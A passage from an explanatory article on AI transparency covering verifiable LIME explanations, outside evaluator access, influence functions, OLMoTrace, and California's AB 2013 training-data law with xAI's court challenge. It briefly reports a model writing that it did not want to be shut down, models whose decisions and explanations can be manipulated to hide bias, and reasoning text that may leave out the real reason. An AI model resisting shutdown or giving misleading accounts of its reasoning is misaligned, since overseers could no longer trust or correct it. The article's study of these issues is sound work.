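1. Before it considers any applications, the bank publishes a commitment to its model's weights.
2. For each application, the bank and the applicant both contribute to the random number that determines LIME's artificial applicants, so the bank cannot pick convenient ones.
3. The bank sends the decision, the LIME explanation and a proof that both came from the committed model.
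4. The applicant's software checks the proof.

In the Austrian credit case, a commitment made before the decision would have ruled out the possibility that the bureau invented its formula afterwards.

In tests with standard LIME on small neural networks, producing a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes on a server with 64 processors, and checking it took at most 0.12 seconds. The proof was no larger than about 13 kilobytes. A variant of LIME that first looks for the nearest input with a different outcome took nearly five minutes. These times and proof sizes are reasonable for a loan decision, but each network had only two layers of 16 units, so the tests are no evidence that the method would work for a large language model.

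ExpProof proves that the bank calculated a LIME explanation correctly, but the explanation itself may still be poor. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a company could train a biased model to produce innocent-looking explanations and then commit to it. The lender in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, whose model treated real and artificial applicants differently, could in principle pass the check by committing to the whole combined model. Catching this would require a test of the model's decisions or a proof of how the company trained it.

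### Access for outside evaluators

The most practical way to scrutinise the largest models while protecting their secrets is to give a few outsiders confidential access, much as a court can examine a credit formula without publishing it. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it would give six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations, including METR. The four publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

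Evaluators allowed to read a model's full reasoning text could compare it with the summaries users see. If they could also access the model's internals, they could change its internal activity and test whether a stated reason affected the answer. Neither check would give competitors millions of examples to train on.

These arrangements depend on the companies' consent, and readers of a redacted report have to trust that the missing parts would not change its conclusions. The arrangements are also designed to assess a model, whereas a refused applicant needs to know about one decision. An evaluator might find that a model's reasoning text leaves out the real reason in a third of cases, but the applicant still wouldn't know whether their case was one of them.

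## Training data: California's disclosure law and xAI's challenge

An outside evaluator with access to a model's reasoning text and weights may still not find out why it behaves as it does, because the cause often lies in its training data. Anthropic traced Claude Opus 4.6's unexpected answers in Russian to badly translated training examples. The hospital shortcut in chest X-ray classifiers came from a difference in pneumonia rates between two sets of images. Most AI companies keep their training data secret. California now requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of theirs, and Elon Musk's xAI, part of SpaceX since February 2026, is trying to overturn that law.

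### Tracing an output to its training examples

*Data attribution* estimates how much each training example contributed to an output. The direct way is to remove one example, retrain the model and compare the results, but for a language model this would take a complete training run for every document. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), by Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang, adapted a shortcut from statistics, the *influence function*.

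Suppose training has found the weights θ̂ that minimise the average error *L* over *n* examples. If one example *z* had counted slightly more, the weights would have shifted, and so would an output *f*. The rate of that change is

*I*(*z*) = −∇*f*(θ̂)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ̂)

The last term, ∇*L*(*z*, θ̂), is the gradient of the error on *z*. With the minus sign, it is the direction in which *z* pulls the weights. *H*, the *Hessian*, is a table of second derivatives that measures how quickly the average error grows when the weights move away from their best values. Multiplying by the inverse of *H* turns the pull of *z* into a shift in the weights. The gradient ∇*f* converts that shift into a change in the output. Removing *z* changes the output by about −*I*(*z*)/*n*.

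In a crude example, a bank predicts the same number of missed payments, θ, for every customer. Three past borrowers missed 2, 4 and 9 payments. If the error for each is ½(θ − *y*)², where *y* is the number they missed, the best prediction is the average, 5. The Hessian is 1 and the third borrower's gradient is 5 − 9 = −4, so that borrower's influence is 4. The formula gives a drop of 4/3 if that borrower is removed, to 3.67, but retraining without them gives 3. The estimate is poor because removing one of three borrowers is a large change. With 1,000 borrowers, the estimated change would be off by only 0.1%.

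For a model with 8 billion weights, the Hessian has 64 billion billion entries, which would take 64 million terabytes to store at one byte each. The method also needs a gradient for every training document, and it assumes that training reached a minimum, which is usually not true of large networks.

Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic got around some of this in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). They approximated the Hessian with much smaller blocks and searched only part of the training data, which let them study models with up to 52 billion weights. In one test, a model had written that it did not want to be shut down. The most influential passages for a small model mainly shared words with that text, while those for the largest model shared its theme. One was a story about a man struggling to survive in a desert. But influence fell almost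 to zero when the researchers reversed the order of key phrases in a passage. The results are estimates, and outsiders cannot repeat the study because they lack both the weights and the data.

### What outsiders can do with open data

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, publishes the training data of its OLMo language models along with their weights and code. In 2025 it released OLMoTrace, a tool that compares a model's answer with the training text in a few seconds:

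1. Find every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training data and cannot be made longer.
2. Keep the stretches made of the rarest words, since common phrases appear everywhere.
3. Retrieve up to ten training documents for each stretch.
4. Rank the documents by how closely they match the whole conversation.

If OLMo states when the Space Needle in Seattle was built, a user can use a tracing tool to open the training documents that contain the same words and judge whether they are reliable. The tool's developers warn that a match does not prove that the document caused the answer. The model could have learned the fact from a page that worded it differently. A researcher could test the cause by training a small model with and without the relevant documents, which is possible only because the data are public.

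Open data also let outsiders find problems that the developer missed or ignored. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory found child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, a public index of images used to train image generators. Outsiders cannot run the same search on a company's private dataset.

### What AB 2013 requires

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024), known as AB 2013, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers of generative AI systems released since January 2022 that Californians can use, including free systems. Popular AI (2026) notes in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that the law has no size threshold and no general exemption for open-weight models. Anyone who substantially modifies a system also counts as a developer, so a bank that fine-tunes a language model and offers it to the public as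 a chatbot could have to publish a summary of its training data.

Developers must post documentation on their own websites that includes a "high-level summary" of the datasets. It must cover 12 topics:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets further the system's intended purpose
3. the number of data points, for which ranges and estimates can be enough
4. the types of data points
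5. whether the data include material under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information
9. whether and why the developer cleaned or otherwise processed the data
10. when the data were collected, and whether collection continues
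11. when the developer first used the datasets
12. whether the developer used synthetic data

The law exempts systems used solely for security and integrity or solely to operate aircraft, as well as national security or defence systems available only to federal bodies. It does not cover most of the models in the earlier cases, because models that score credit, assess defendants' risk or classify X-rays are not generative.

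AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own. LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, expects the state's attorney general to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law.

### What the companies published

OpenAI's summary covers its systems together and groups their data into broad sources. According to Popular AI, these include public material, partnership data, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and OpenAI says it began collecting data around 2018. xAI's disclosure also names broad groups, including public internet data and third-party material. LawAI reports that Anthropic has published a summary too.

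The disclosure can tell users, for example, that their conversations may become training data. But an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok, xAI's chatbot, was trained on one of their drawings learns at most the type of source and the collection period to investigate. The law does not require a searchable list of works. A summary covering all of a company's systems also cannot show which data led to a particular behavior in one model.

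By contrast, Ai2 published the exact mix for the main training stage of its 2024 model, OLMo 2. Of 3.9 trillion tokens, about 95% came from filtered web pages and 2% from computer code. Academic papers, mathematics and Wikipedia made up most of the rest. Anyone can download the data and check these figures, which is not possible with the OpenAI and xAI summaries.

### A secret that xAI did not identify

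xAI sued on December 29, 2025, and published its own short disclosure the next day. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), it asked the federal court to suspend enforcement while the case continued. An *injunction* of this kind requires the company to show, among other things, that it will probably win.

xAI's first claim rests on the Takings Clause of the US Constitution, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without compensation. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can count as property under the clause. xAI claims trade secrets in the sources of its datasets, their sizes, and its methods of cleaning and refining them. It says it protects this information with confidentiality agreements, secure storage, and access limited by role and time. These measures would help it show that it took reasonable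 steps to keep the information secret, as trade secret law requires.

xAI uses legal data as an example of why the information is valuable. Many developers might use the courts' own websites, but some might find useful material in less obvious places, such as Justia, a free legal website. A rival who learned of that source could use it too. xAI argues that the right balance of text, images and audio is valuable for the same reason, even if each source is public.

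The argument is plausible, but the example describes what developers in general might do and doesn't identify anything that xAI did. Judge Jesus Bernal raised this problem when he refused the injunction on March 4, 2026. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he found that xAI had not alleged that its datasets were unique, that they were meaningfully larger or smaller than its rivals', or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets in principle, but objected to xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026).

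A company cannot easily describe a secret in a public complaint without revealing it. But courts regularly accept such details under seal, so xAI can still try to prove its claim with specific evidence.

### Compelled speech

xAI's second claim is that the law forces it to speak, which the First Amendment restricts. The result depends largely on which test the courts apply:

| Test | What California must show |
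|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law serves a compelling interest and is tightly fitted to it |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
| *Zauderer*, for factual commercial disclosures | The disclosure is factual and uncontroversial, and neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome |

xAI asks for strict scrutiny because AB 2013 dictates the content of the disclosure. It also argues that California wants to influence what its models say by exposing supposedly biased data. As evidence, it quotes a legislative analysis that mentions data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases". Bernal rejected this because the phrase came from the California Labor Federation, which had lobbied for the bill, and did not appear in the law itself.

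Bernal decided that the summaries were probably commercial speech, since they help people compare products, and applied intermediate scrutiny. xAI had argued that ordinary consumers cannot use information about datasets and care only about how well a model performs. It already publishes test results in documents called *model cards*. Bernal found it hard to believe that no consumer could use the dataset information. He was less certain whether the law required more disclosure than necessary, because neither side had yet produced enough evidence. According to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), his order said xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", but an injunction requires a likelihood of success.

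Test scores in model cards are also hard to interpret without information about the training data, because a model can score well on a test if the questions and answers were in that data. The high-level summary that California requires would rarely show whether they were, since it need not list individual tests. This problem is therefore a stronger argument for access to the data than for the summary.

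### One hundred words or one hundred pages

xAI's third claim is that AB 2013 is too vague. The law does not define "dataset" or specify how detailed a high-level summary must be. xAI complains that it cannot tell whether to write 100 words or 100 pages, or whether a plain "yes" is enough on intellectual property. Bernal was not persuaded, pointing out that xAI itself used the word "dataset" without difficulty and that a law can give fair warning without listing everything it requires.

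xAI is on firmer ground about the level of detail, but this argument weakens its claim about trade secrets. If a short, general answer is enough, the law takes no secret. xAI says its own disclosure revealed none. The company could therefore lose a secret only if California demanded more, and the state has not explained how much more it might demand. Its lawyers did not rule out action against xAI. For that reason, Bernal rejected California's argument that xAI had no right to sue at all.

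### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, and Bernal paused his own proceedings. California replied that the law asks only for high-level descriptions and that xAI had still not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. In its last brief, according to Popular AI, xAI answered that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect.

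Outside groups sided with California. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) compares the summary to an ingredient label and asks the court to apply the lenient *Zauderer* test. It mentions parents who want to know whether a chatbot's training data contained abuse material, and companies worried about legal liability for the AI products they buy. *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), from the Knight Institute, a free speech centre at Columbia University, also favours a lenient standard for accurate information about commercial products.

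A food label lists each ingredient by name, in order of weight, without giving the recipe. The summaries from OpenAI and xAI are more like a label that reads "plant products, animal products and additives". Requiring less detail better protects trade secrets, but makes it harder for California to show that the summaries help consumers.

At the hearing on November 18, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had published no decision by November 28, and AB 2013 remains in force. The appeal concerns only the temporary injunction, so Bernal could still have to rule on the constitutional questions whatever the appeals judges decide. A broad ruling for xAI could affect other laws. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* names California's SB 53 as one of them, which requires the largest developers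 to publish their safety frameworks.

### The European template

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. The duty began in August 2025 for new models, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for older ones. The European Commission published a template for these summaries in July 2025. It settles several matters that California left open:

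| | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Number of data points, with ranges and estimates allowed | Broad bands, such as 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens of text |
| Web pages | Sources or owners of the datasets | The top 10% of scraped domains by amount of content, with a shorter list for small companies |
| Licensed data | Whether the developer bought or licensed datasets | Whether the provider has licences from rights holders, and for which types of content |
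| Copyright | Whether datasets contain protected material | What the provider did to respect owners who opted out |
| Trade secrets | No specific provision | Less detail for private and licensed data |

EU lawmakers wanted the summary to be comprehensive but not technically detailed, and they explicitly mentioned trade secrets. The template therefore requires little information about individual licensing deals but much more about the open web. Illustrators could look for their portfolio sites in the list of domains, but a site's absence would prove little, because small sites may fall outside the top 10%.

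The domain list covers the kind of information that xAI calls a trade secret in California. Once a company publishes the list in Europe, competitors everywhere can read it, so the company can hardly claim in an American court that those domains are secret. It could still protect its cleaning methods, licensed sources and the exact proportions of its data mix.

### A falling transparency score

Voluntary disclosure remains limited. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-led project, scores companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their flagship models, from how they obtained the data to how people use the model. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in the December 2025 edition, by Alexander Wan and colleagues. In that edition, IBM scored 95 and OpenAI 35, while xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last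 with 14. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

Part of the fall comes from changes to the index, so the fall does not show that every company became more secretive. The researchers replaced many indicators, including those on how companies acquire data, and added xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The scores also date from before AB 2013 took effect. Summaries as broad as those from OpenAI and xAI would probably earn few extra points, because the index gives points for specific information.

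IBM's score is more relevant to the legal dispute than the average because it shows that a commercial developer can disclose a great deal and stay in business. IBM was the only company that described its training data in enough detail for outside researchers to reproduce the dataset. But it sells mainly to other companies, which value assurances about where the data came from, so secrecy may be worth more to a company competing to build the strongest chatbot.

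### Which reasons trade-secret law protects

Companies have several reasons to keep training data secret. The law most directly protects their interest in stopping rivals from copying the mix of data. If a developer has learned through expensive experiments that a certain proportion of code improves a model's reasoning, a rival who knew the figure could skip the experiments. Distillation is a similar worry, but the rival copies the model's answers instead of its data mix. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that lawyers see AI companies turning to trade-secret suits against competitors and former employees.

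As LawAI explains, a company can more easily claim trade secret protection for "nuts and bolts" information, such as a specific recipe, than for general descriptions that reveal little about its strategy. For example, using public web pages is not much of a secret when everyone in the industry does it. Dataset sizes are a harder case, because a rival could use exact figures for every dataset to calculate each one's share of the training mix. Broad ranges would prevent this while still showing whether a source was large or small.

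However much a company spends on cleaning its data, trade secret law protects the resulting information only if its secrecy gives it value. Publishing a summary also preserves much of the value of that investment, because a competitor who reads that a company removed duplicates still has to write the software and process the text. SCHUFA likewise published its scoring points without giving competitors its repayment records.

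Raw training data may contain medical details or private messages, so privacy is a good reason not to release it, but that is a matter for data protection law. Privacy is a poor argument against AB 2013, which requires developers to disclose whether their data includes personal information but not to publish that information. People whose messages were used to train a model have more to gain from knowing this than from secrecy.

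The remaining reason is the risk of copyright suits, which can be very expensive. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a suit by authors over pirated copies of their books. Trade-secret law is not meant to protect companies from such claims. In its own motion, xAI relies on the principle that a secret must be valuable to a competitor, and avoiding a lawsuit is a different kind of value. The EU treats the same risk as a reason for disclosure, since one stated purpose of its summaries is to help copyright holders enforce their rights.

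In practice the two motives are hard to separate, because a list of books can be useful to both a rival and an author's lawyer. A company can call the list a competitive secret even if it is mainly worried about being sued. Courts can let the other side inspect the data under a protective order, as in the criminal cases over DNA software, but somebody has to sue first. Even then, the answers may be incomplete. In a copyright case in September 2026, Meta identified only nine magazine issues, spread over 17 years, that it had used for training. The judge said this "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.
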